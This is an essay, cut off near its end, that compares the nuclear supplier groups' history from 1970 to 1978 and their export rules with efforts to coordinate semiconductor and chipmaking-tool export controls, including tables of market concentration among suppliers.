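# Nuclear supplier cartels as a model for coordinating semiconductor exports

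## What a supplier regime is and what nuclear and chip suppliers sell

A supplier regime is a group of exporting states that use their national laws to apply the same terms of sale to the same list of sensitive goods. The nuclear trade has two such regimes. The Zangger Committee has met since 1971 and has 39 members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which the main exporters formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48. Together, these states sell most of what a country needs for a nuclear power programme, and they have agreed on what a buyer must promise before they ship any of it.

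A handful of states hold a comparable position in advanced computer chips. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a Georgetown University policy brief, Khan (2021) placed the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea at the centre of this group and proposed that the chip-producing states set up a new forum to align their export controls. Whether the nuclear groups are a good model for such a forum depends on what those groups do and how closely chips resemble nuclear goods.

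### How an export licence works

A government that controls exports keeps a list of items that need permission to leave the country, with a technical description of each. To ship a listed item, a firm applies to the licensing authority and states what the item is, who will receive it and how the buyer will use it. Officials judge whether the buyer might misuse the item or pass it on, then refuse the licence or grant it, sometimes with conditions. Licensing also covers drawings, software and know-how. Under American rules, an employer may need a licence to show controlled technical data to a foreign employee, even in the same building.

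Some goods need a licence even if they are not on any list. Since 2004, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has said that members should have a "catch-all" rule in national law, which covers unlisted items if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use them for a nuclear explosive.

The effect of export controls depends heavily on officials' default when they review an application. Khan found that when American officials judged applications for chipmaking tools case by case, they typically approved them, and the controls had little effect. Khan wanted a presumption of denial whenever the buyer was a Chinese fab (a chip factory), so that the applicant would have to show why the sale should go ahead. Two countries with identical control lists can therefore allow very different exports. A single refusal can also matter a lot. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence under which the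 toolmaker ASML could have shipped its most advanced machines to China.

A licensing authority generally controls only what leaves its own territory. The main exception is the United States, which claims control over some goods that foreign firms make with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. For other countries, refusing a license achieves little if a supplier elsewhere fills the order, and a supplier regime is meant to address this problem.

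### Treaty, regime and embargo

Members of a supplier regime make each other a political promise and carry it out at home, whereas states that ratify a treaty take on duties under international law. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) description of itself, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's guidelines have no legal force of their own. Each government decides on its own licence applications, and the group never rules on them collectively. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork. It also has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. A Korean exporter who ships a reactor part without a licence breaks Korean law, but if the Korean government itself issued a licence contrary to the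 guidelines, the other members would have no tribunal to take it to.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member group for conventional arms and related technology, is also a set of political commitments, though even a specialist like Khan calls it a treaty.

An embargo forbids sales to a destination whatever the buyer promises. UN Security Council resolutions impose one on North Korea, prohibiting the supply of every item on the NSG's lists. Members of a supplier regime, by contrast, expect to keep trading. By the group's own account in the IAEA circular, cooperation is the principle and restriction the exception, and almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. That account is presumably flattering, but it fits the group's structure, because members have no procedure for setting a limit on supply.

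A supplier regime can work as an embargo for some buyers. Since 1992 the NSG has required inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities as a condition of supply, though it exempted India in 2008. A state that wants to keep a weapons programme cannot accept that condition, so for that state it amounts to an embargo on the listed goods. Khan's chip proposal is much closer to an embargo. It would deny advanced tools to Chinese fabs whatever promises they made, but would still allow chip sales to China for peaceful commercial uses.

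### In what sense a cartel

In the ordinary economic sense, a cartel fixes price or output. *Canada's role in the international uranium cartel* (Stewart, 1981) defines an international producer cartel as an agreement among raw-material suppliers in different countries to raise a price by restricting exports and fixing prices.

The uranium industry had a real cartel. According to the editors' note to *Uranium Cartel Rules for Orderly Marketing of Uranium* (1977), it ran from 1972 until about early 1975 and included companies in Canada, France, South Africa and Australia, along with the British-based Rio Tinto-Zinc. Time's *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout* described how a paid secretariat in Paris chose which member would win an order, set the price, and had another member submit a higher, losing bid. The price of uranium rose from about $6 to $41 a pound in some three years, but the hearing printed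 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *International Uranium Supply and Demand* (1977) did not settle the dispute over how much of the rise the cartel caused.

NSG members fix the terms of access. They don't set prices or quotas or divide up customers, and they compete hard for reactor contracts. The political scientist Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), uses "supplier cartel" in this sense, for an arrangement that can regulate transfers of nuclear material and technology. Without one, Gheorghe argues, buyers play the sellers off against each other and get better products, better prices and looser terms of use. The looser terms are the dangerous part, because terms of use determine who may inspect a plant and what its owner may do with the output. A supplier regime is a cartel only on these terms, so a buyer can still haggle over the price of a reactor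 but should find that every seller requires the same inspections.

*India's Participation in the NSG* (Biswas, 2015) records long-standing criticism from outsiders that the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a cartel or a club. The group's public documents replaced "membership" with "participation", and an official who helped draft them said the change was meant to discourage that conclusion. An article on the website South Asian Voices still describes "a cartel of 48 countries" that gives access only to the like-minded.

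The group answers that its members, most of whom import nuclear goods themselves, have to give the same assurances as anyone else. This addresses the charge of unequal terms, but not the complaint that outsiders had no part in writing them, which the IAEA circular acknowledges.

### What nuclear suppliers sell

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. There are two ways to get it. The first is to enrich natural uranium, which contains less than one per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. A few per cent is enough for most power reactors, while a weapon typically needs around 90 per cent. The second is to run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and then reprocess the spent fuel, which means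 separating out the plutonium chemically. The owner can then use the plutonium in new fuel or in a bomb.

The nuclear exports Gheorghe lists include research reactors, power reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, uranium, plutonium and training. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the sensitive items, because a state with a working plant of either kind can stay within reach of a weapon without running a weapons programme, which Gheorghe calls hedging. NSG members have agreed to take particular care over these sales.

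Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material. A state declares what it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration against measurements at the plants. Inspectors can report a suspected diversion but cannot physically stop a government from taking the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

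The exporters' side of that bargain is Article III.2, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives in full. Each party undertakes not to provide either of two things to a state without nuclear weapons, for peaceful purposes, unless the nuclear material comes under safeguards:

- source or special fissionable material (roughly, natural uranium and thorium in the first case, enriched uranium and plutonium in the second);
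- equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material.

The safeguards apply to the nuclear material rather than the equipment, so a firm that sells centrifuge parts meets the condition only if the uranium that will pass through them is open to inspection. The article does not cover sales to the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed (those that had tested a device before 1967). The drafters did not specify which equipment counts as "especially designed or prepared", so the Zangger Committee compiled a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

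Much useful equipment falls outside this definition. A precision machine tool, for example, can shape parts for centrifuges or for cars. It is a dual-use item, meaning a good with ordinary industrial uses that can also serve a weapons programme or another controlled purpose. Iraq, a party to the NPT, bought dual-use goods before 1991 and used them to build equipment it could not easily have imported. The NSG has kept a separate list of dual-use items, with separate guidelines, since 1992.

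Nuclear buyers can also cite Article IV of the treaty, which affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment. The chip trade has no equivalent of this clause for buyers or of Article III.2 for exporters.

### What chip suppliers sell

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia graphics processor, performs huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. These multiplications make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory next to it. This memory consists of chips stacked in layers, with a very wide connection to the processor.

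Nvidia designs its accelerators but doesn't manufacture them. Its engineers use specialised design software and send the finished design to a company such as Taiwan's TSMC, whose factories, called foundries, make chips to other firms' designs. Other plants test the chips and package them, which for an accelerator includes joining the processor and memory. Khan counts more than 1,000 steps across many countries. A government could require licences for the design software, the materials, the factory's tools, the finished chips, or even the renting of computing power over the internet.

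Inside the foundry, machines build circuits on a disc of silicon by repeating a cycle many times. Deposition tools lay down a very thin film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating over it. Etching tools then cut away the film wherever the pattern has left it exposed, and inspection tools check for faults before the next layer goes on.

Lithography largely determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. The industry grades its processes by "node". Node names such as 7 nm and 5 nm no longer measure any particular part of the chip, but each new node roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area. Older chips can perform the same computations at a higher cost. Khan estimated in 2021 that a buyer cut off from everything at 16 nm and below would have to use chips about five times as costly as 5 nm chips, then the most advanced.

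Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) through a thin layer of water, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. Air and glass both absorb light of that wavelength, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors, and it is very hard to build. In Khan's account, only these two kinds of machine could mass-produce chips at 28 nm and below, and mass production at 5 nm required EUV. The 5 nm limit is partly economic. A factory can print finer lines with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds errors.

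The closest nuclear equivalent of a lithography machine is probably an enrichment plant, since owning either takes a country part of the way to making the sensitive product at home. Both are also hard to hide. Chipmaking tools fill rooms and damage easily, the seller's engineers usually help install them, and Khan knew of no case of diversion in China. Accelerators, by contrast, are small, and firms sell them in very large numbers.

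The comparison fails on the purpose of the goods. Trigger-list equipment is made to handle nuclear material, which every nuclear weapon requires and inspectors can weigh. The same model of accelerator, however, can read hospital scans or help design a missile. Under the nuclear groups' own classification, nearly everything in the chip supply chain therefore belongs with the dual-use items, for which officials have to judge the buyer as well as the product. Khan's proposed controls on finished chips accordingly depend on the customer and the intended use, with the Chinese military and supercomputing centres among the first customers to refuse.

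## How nuclear exporters reached common rules, 1970 to 1978

Between 1970 and 1978, the main nuclear exporters went from a treaty clause that nobody could apply with confidence to a published set of common rules, working through two groups. The Zangger Committee, meeting in Vienna, worked out what the NPT already required of exporters. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, meeting in London, tried to go beyond the treaty, and what France would accept largely determined how far it went.

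### The Vienna meetings

When the treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, Article III.2 obliged the exporters that had joined it to require safeguards on certain equipment, but did not specify which. Reactor coolant pumps were a typical borderline case. A government that included them would have to insist on inspections, and its manufacturers might lose the order to a competitor whose government did not include them. According to Nonproarchive's *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), which summarises Foreign Office papers, British officials worked to keep the list of equipment requiring safeguards as short as possible, and the pumps stayed off it.

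Fifteen states that had joined the treaty or expected to do so began meeting in Vienna in March 1971 to settle the question. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the committee. According to the committee's own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the members were to define the equipment and agree on conditions and procedures for exporting it "on a basis of fair commercial competition". This condition was essential to the bargain because a government could be strict without losing sales only if its competitors were equally strict. The members treated fair competition as a guiding principle, according to the United Nations' *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995).

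Members of the Zangger Committee reached consensus in 1972 on two memoranda, one for nuclear material and one for equipment, according to the committee's *History*. A buyer outside the treaty would have to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive, accept safeguards, and impose the same conditions if it resold the goods. Members also agreed to tell one another confidentially each year what they had exported or licensed to such buyers. The memoranda stayed unpublished for two years. In *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, a history based on American, French and Indian archives, Sarkar (2019) attributes the delay to the Soviet Union, which was slow to take part.

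Each government accepted the memoranda in an exchange of notes with the others and undertook to apply them through its own export law. All but three then sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, enclosing the texts and asking him to circulate them to member states. The IAEA published the letters on 3 September 1974 as information circular INFCIRC/209. Legally, these were separate but matching declarations. No parliament had to ratify them, and members could later amend the list by the same procedure. The London group used the same method in 1978.

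The committee behind INFCIRC/209 began meeting three years before India's nuclear test and had agreed on the document's substance two years before it. The committee was therefore not a response to India, even though INFCIRC/209 appeared less than four months after the test.

### India's test and the gaps it exposed

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that the reactor can run on unenriched uranium. Drawing on British archives, Ian Stewart explains in *Finally a functional regime* (2025) that CIRUS had no safeguards partly because Canada and India had agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. A month after the test, the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, admitted to Canada's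 foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to a record in *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), which William Burr compiled for the National Security Archive.

India had accepted the reactor as a gift of civilian technology, run it, and separated the plutonium from the spent fuel. This did not break the NPT, which India never signed. The Vienna rules would have covered a new sale of this kind, since a member of the committee could not have supplied CIRUS in 1974 without safeguards and a promise not to make explosives. But the rules left two other gaps, and American officials had noticed both before the test.

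France, a large exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and so stayed out of the committee. In March 1974 an interagency committee in Washington warned that other suppliers might ignore the Vienna recommendations if they feared that France would undercut them by selling listed items without safeguards. Western suppliers had already met as a group in the 1960s, according to Isabel Anstey, a historian of the trigger lists on whose work Stewart draws. That effort produced no common system because France insisted on judging its exports case by case.

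The other gap was in the treaty itself. Article III.2 did not discourage the sale of enrichment or reprocessing plants, as long as the material in them was under safeguards. It also covered equipment but not know-how, so a buyer could learn from an imported plant and build a second one that no supplier had a right to inspect. The same March 1974 paper proposed talks with other suppliers on "new constraints" for these technologies. American officials therefore had the idea of a second suppliers' group before India's test, and the test made Kissinger interested in it.

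Even that took a while. The White House was preoccupied with Watergate and reacted mildly, and Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974 he agreed to go ahead, but complained that he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" against a danger that would reach fifty other countries first. His advisers offered him either a large, well-publicised conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the quiet meeting.

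Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that enlarging the Zangger Committee would not work because the committee had tied its work to the NPT, which made it unacceptable to France. He said it might have been wiser to write the Vienna conclusions in broader terms.

### The price of French attendance

In the autumn of 1974 the United States sent the other prospective members a paper with five proposals:

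- suppliers would sell to states without nuclear weapons only under agreements on peaceful use;
- IAEA safeguards would cover the supplied goods and any nuclear material produced with them;
- suppliers would show "special restraint" over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- buyers would have to protect materials and plants physically, against theft for example;
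- stricter conditions might apply to sensitive sales in regions at risk of conflict.

The items on safeguards, peaceful use and physical protection were close to what most exporters already did. The other two items put actual orders at risk. In the American version, "special restraint" meant that a buyer of a sensitive plant should open its whole nuclear programme to inspection and share ownership of the plant with other countries.

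By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a meeting. West Germany would come "if all key suppliers" did, which meant France. Japan had not replied. American officials thought neither West Germany nor Japan would join without France, so France, the one major exporter that rejected the treaty, could decide whether the new group would exist.

French diplomats said they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and finding themselves isolated in it. They refused to create any institution and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that restricted strategic exports to the communist bloc. The French government was also divided. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who took office in May 1974, worried about proliferation and wanted better relations with Washington. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, led the Gaullists and sided with the French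 Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted the exports. Sarkar adds that Gaullists saw some merit in the spread of nuclear weapons, because it would weaken the superpowers' dominance and give a middle power like France more room to act.

Kissinger secured French attendance in April 1975 with written assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its meetings would be informal and confidential, and that no decision would apply to contracts a supplier had already signed. French officials had predicted that the result would be the least common denominator. George Vest, the State Department official who ran the talks, did not dispute this and said it was "the nature of such activities". Burr, writing for the National Security Archive, judges that the Americans had no choice, which seems right because two more suppliers would have stayed away with France. But the assurance about existing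 contracts was a serious concession, because it protected French sales of reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, which were among the transactions that most worried Washington.

### What the London meetings settled

Seven countries met in London on 23 April 1975: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. (The date comes from the American staff record, *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*; Burr gives 25 April.) They readily agreed that a buyer should renounce explosive use, accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought, guard it properly, and attach the same terms to any resale.

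The suppliers disagreed over enrichment and reprocessing. France did not object to multinational ownership of such plants, but would not require a buyer to put its entire fuel cycle under safeguards. West Germany generally backed France, and the remaining delegations would not accept stricter terms than France did. Elliott and Lodal, who worked on the National Security Council staff, reported this to Kissinger, and their colleagues drafted the next American paper around the strongest terms they thought France would accept. That draft would have given the supplier a share in running the plant and a say over where the buyer reprocessed its fuel, instead of requiring safeguards on the entire fuel cycle. The buyer would also have needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium to weapons grade, and the same terms would have applied to any copy of the plant.

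The argument over whether safeguards should cover a buyer's whole fuel cycle peaked at the third meeting, in September 1975. Suppose a country has two reactors, one imported and one built at home. Under "project safeguards", inspectors see only the imported reactor. Under "full-scope safeguards", they see both, so the country can't use the import to free its own reactor for weapons work. Canada, which had supplied the reactor India used for its nuclear test, pressed hard for full-scope safeguards, as Vest (1975) reported in *Memorandum from George S. Vest to Secretary of State*. The French replied that this amounted to imposing the NPT on countries that had refused it, as France itself had.

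Stewart found a British count of the suppliers' positions from just before that meeting. Four of the seven favoured full-scope safeguards, which the group did not adopt until 1992, and two others would go along if France did. The United States had included the idea in its opening paper, but Kissinger would not press it for fear of losing France. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, complained to him over lunch about "crass business interests".

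British officials also explored a way around the problem. Under a principle they called "contamination", any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. If a buyer reprocessed spent fuel from an imported reactor in its own plant, inspectors could follow the fuel there. A French version covered any material produced in an exported facility. The French argued that this would have practically the same effect as the Canadian proposal without requiring a general pledge. The principle would not have covered a programme that kept its own material entirely separate. The group deferred the whole question when a last British compromise failed in November.

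The seven completed their guidelines at that November meeting, and the French government approved them by about the end of the month. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in exporting sensitive plants and technology and to consult one another about difficult cases. The Americans had wanted a firm rule giving the supplier a part in running any enrichment or reprocessing plant, but the guidelines only called on suppliers to encourage this. The seven did adopt the rule on copies, which required a buyer who built a plant with imported know-how to open it to inspection. France also made sure that the guidelines applied to sales to every state without nuclear weapons, whether or not it had joined the NPT, because it did not want to appear to discriminate in favour of a treaty it had rejected. Vest told Kissinger that the text closed many loopholes in earlier agreements, though it could not stop a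 country that developed the technology on its own.

During 1976 and 1977 the group admitted eight more members: Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. It made little further progress on the rules. At the November 1976 meeting, just after Jimmy Carter's election, the American delegates could neither propose nor accept anything until the new administration took office, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). Carter's officials then reversed Kissinger's approach and campaigned for full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany still refused. French diplomats talked of leaving, saying the group had "fully achieved" its objectives.

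Carter cared most about reprocessing, and he moved that subject to a different forum, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a technical study that began in October 1977 and included buyers as well as sellers. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that this had shelved the safeguards question. The move also gave the suppliers a reason to stop meeting in London. At their last session, on 20 and 21 September 1977, the fifteen members agreed to publish what they had agreed so far.

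The fifteen governments in the London group had little reason left to keep their guidelines secret. Details had been leaking to the press since 1975, exporters needed to know the rules to follow them, and countries including Iran, Brazil and Yugoslavia complained that the group violated their right to nuclear trade under Article IV of the NPT. The State Department hesitated because the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, and publication would draw attention to the omission. It eventually agreed, hoping to quiet talk of a "secret cartel". The governments wrote to the IAEA in January 1978, and the agency published the guidelines in February as INFCIRC/254. The group did not meet again for more than thirteen years, although the Zangger Committee continued its work.

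### The three plant sales

The guidelines did not apply to three pending sales of sensitive plants: French reprocessing plants for South Korea and Pakistan, and a West German package for Brazil. The United States had to deal with each sale outside the London meetings by pressing the seller, the buyer or both.

South Korea gave way first. The French had told the Americans that they would not obstruct pressure on their customers, and they much preferred the customer to cancel. If Seoul withdrew, the French government would not owe its industry compensation, and Chirac's supporters could not accuse Giscard of taking orders from Washington. American officials pressed South Korea, and it dropped the contract in January 1976. Around that time, Elliott and Marcum passed on a report, in a memorandum for the White House, that France had decided to export no more reprocessing technology.

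If so, the decision did not yet extend to Pakistan. Its atomic energy commission had signed a contract, which Sarkar dates to December 1974, with the French firm Saint-Gobain Nouvelle Technique. In March 1976 France, Pakistan and the IAEA concluded a safeguards agreement for the reprocessing plant. Kissinger visited both countries that August to argue against the sale, and Chirac publicly refused to discuss it, citing French sovereignty. Chirac resigned later that month. Giscard then set up a council on nuclear exports, which gave the foreign ministry some oversight of the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1976 France announced that it would authorise no new sales of reprocessing plants, but the existing contract with Pakistan remained. British officials noted in January 1977 that France had done all it could to signal that it was willing to cancel, but that Pakistan would not yield before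 its March election. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would not deliver. By then Pakistan was also pursuing enrichment, using parts that were not on any export control list.

From the American side, West Germany's nuclear agreement with Brazil was a failure. The June 1975 agreement, which the press called the nuclear deal of the century, offered Brazil the whole fuel cycle, including a process that enriches uranium by blowing it through tiny curved nozzles. The summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* record that American officials had questioned the Germans about the safeguards in March and April 1975 and were told that the terms were the best Bonn could get. At the end of 1976 a West German official still insisted that the agreement could not change, although he conceded that something had to be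 done about Carter's concerns. West Germany never cancelled the agreement, but Brazil eventually built only a small part of what it had ordered, mainly because it ran short of money in the 1980s.

According to Sarkar, the outcomes differed because the French nuclear industry belonged largely to the state, so a president who wanted to restrain it could eventually do so. In West Germany the exporters were private companies, and both Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and the ministry that licensed nuclear exports favoured them. These firms also needed foreign orders because the domestic market was shrinking as protesters occupied reactor sites. The chip trade looks more like the West German case, since private firms sell the machines and chips and depend heavily on sales abroad.

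### Why agreement was possible

India's test made the talks urgent, but more so for some exporters than for others. The oil price rise of 1973 mattered more to France and West Germany because it had brought them many customers for nuclear power. News of the loosely safeguarded Brazilian deal kept American officials moving in early 1975. After the guidelines were finished, no comparable event pushed the members further until inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), who took part in the London meetings for Poland, blames the long pause on some suppliers' commercial interests rather than on the Cold War.

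Agreement was easier because there were only seven supplier governments, and each could tell who was holding out. They deliberately kept the group small. In November 1975 they considered inviting Australia, a potential uranium supplier, but decided against it because an invitation on that ground would have led to others for South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The United States could set terms more or less alone while it dominated the trade, but its position was already weakening. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 per cent, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent. A National Security Council study of December 1974 warned that customers could now turn to suppliers with looser controls, and recommended a suppliers' conference for that reason.

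The United States still had plenty to offer France. It supplied highly enriched uranium to the French civilian programme, and French reactors used designs licensed from the American firm Westinghouse. In September 1975 a State Department memorandum recommended making progress on several French requests to get more cooperation on nuclear exports. These included permission to sell reactors to the Soviet Union and fewer American checks on the Westinghouse designs. Kissinger later advised President Ford to let France buy a CYBER 76, an American supercomputer, for its nuclear weapons programme, and wrote that this could help in tightening the suppliers' guidelines. This meant helping France's weapons programme in order to keep reprocessing plants from other countries, and it worked reasonably well. West Germany had no comparable list of requests, and American pressure achieved less there. American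 leverage was also fragile. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission had stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium, which alarmed the allies that depended on them and encouraged France and West Germany to develop their own technology.

The Soviet Union belonged to the group from the first meeting. It was not yet a major exporter, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and followed the treaty's norms in its own nuclear dealings, and Kissinger's staff assumed it had to be invited. They approached Moscow in October 1974, before they had an answer from France. They worried most that the Soviets would dislike being the only communist state among American allies, so they proposed to describe the seven countries as the core of a larger group that could include Soviet allies. Three of those allies joined in 1976 and 1977.

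Soviet diplomats were stricter than some of America's allies. At the seventh meeting, in the spring of 1977, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring safeguards on the full fuel cycle, and most delegations except the French supported it, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). Later that year the Soviet Union joined Britain and West Germany in asking for the meetings to continue. Still, Strulak remembered a "rather frigid formality" in London. The Cold War also limited what members would discuss, and American officials hesitated to invite Brazil partly because they did not want the Soviets to follow American talks with Brazil.

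The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and the rules did not touch their own arsenals. American chip controls target China, the main rival of the United States, so a chip suppliers' group would have to do without the kind of help the Soviet Union gave in London.

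## Who can supply nuclear goods and who can supply chips and chipmaking tools

The suppliers who met in London needed one another because a buyer refused by one could usually order from another. Chip suppliers have that problem only with goods that more than one country sells. The number of firms can be misleading because a government licenses every exporter on its territory, so three American competitors are all subject to the same export policy.

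The table counts both firms and governments. On the chip side it leaves out Chinese firms, which sell mostly at home.

| Goods | Main sellers | Home governments |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 7: Rosatom, EDF, KHNP, CNNC, Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi, Candu | Russia, France, South Korea, China, United States, Canada |
| Enrichment, as a service | 4: Rosatom, Urenco, CNNC, Orano | Russia, Britain, Netherlands, Germany, China, France |
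| Reprocessing, as a service | 2: Orano, Rosatom | France, Russia |
| Nuclear dual-use goods | A few to dozens per item, perhaps more | Most industrial countries |
| EUV lithography | 1: ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography | 2: ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Deposition and etching tools | 5: Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International, Kokusai Electric | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
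| Inspection tools | 4: KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | United States, Japan |
| Leading-edge foundries | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Accelerator design | 3: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States |

### Reactors, enrichment and fuel

A country that wants a power reactor can usually get several bids. The Czech government considered Korean, French and American offers before it signed with South Korea's KHNP in 2025. Russia's Rosatom has the most foreign projects, including plants in Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, while China has exported power reactors only to Pakistan.

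Enrichment has fewer sellers. Four firms do almost all commercial enrichment worldwide, and Rosatom has roughly two-fifths of the capacity. They sell it as a service, so the customer supplies uranium, gets enriched uranium back and never handles a centrifuge. Hardly anyone sells enrichment plants, though Russia has sold centrifuge plants to China. In western Europe, a joint company makes the centrifuges for both Urenco and Orano, and the British, Dutch, German and French governments jointly control any transfer of its technology under treaties of 1970 and 2005.

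New suppliers can still appear unexpectedly. In 1999 the United States Enrichment Corporation, a private company the government had created to lead domestic enrichment, gave up on the American laser process. When General Electric bought the rights to Silex, an Australian laser process, in 2006, few people even in the industry noticed, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*.

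Only France and Russia still reprocess spent fuel for foreign customers on any scale, because Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022. Uranium is much easier to find. Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's supply, and Canada, Namibia and Australia mine much of the rest. Switching suppliers of finished fuel is harder, because each assembly fits a particular reactor design. Countries with Russian reactors bought their fuel from Russia for decades, until Westinghouse developed a compatible version.

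### Tools, factories and chips

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It also sells most immersion DUV machines, with Nikon a distant second. Chipmakers have more choice of supplier for the other steps. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete in both deposition and etching, and ASM International and Kokusai Electric specialise in deposition. KLA sells more than half of all inspection tools.

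*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, compares the layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A single seller gives 10,000, and three equal sellers give about 3,333. The paper's values are:

- 2,030 for chip design software, where three firms hold 74 per cent;
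- 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory;
- 8,100 for advanced packaging, of which TSMC does roughly 90 per cent.

The memory figure is well above 3,333, the value for three equal shares, so the three makers are far from equal. If the two smaller ones have similar shares, the leader, SK Hynix, has about 57 per cent. The packaging figure is 90 squared, so it leaves out every firm except TSMC and is slightly too low.

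The same paper puts the top five firms' share of the overall market for chipmaking tools at 70 per cent. That understates how concentrated supply is, because a factory can't replace a lithography machine with an etching tool, and shares within a single class of tool are often much higher. Citing a 2021 study, the paper also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic manufacturing at 92 per cent and the share of one firm, evidently Nvidia, in AI accelerators at about 86 per cent. The Taiwanese figure is probably too high by now, since TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024.

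Nvidia's main rivals are also American. AMD sells its own accelerators, and Broadcom helps large data-centre operators such as Google design theirs, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Very few factories can make any of these chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20.

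The supplier base is broader in materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Among Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. Three large groups, Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products, supply high-purity gases.

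### The comparison with 6 to 59 manufacturers

Writers on AI governance often say that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while steps in the chip supply chain have one to three.

The comparison appears in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which likens AI training to uranium enrichment. The appendix makes the fairly modest claim that some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence announced the report, it wrote that some steps have one to three companies. Later that year, co-author Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that "many" steps have one to three, and that the figure of 6 to 59 nuclear manufacturers is worldwide.

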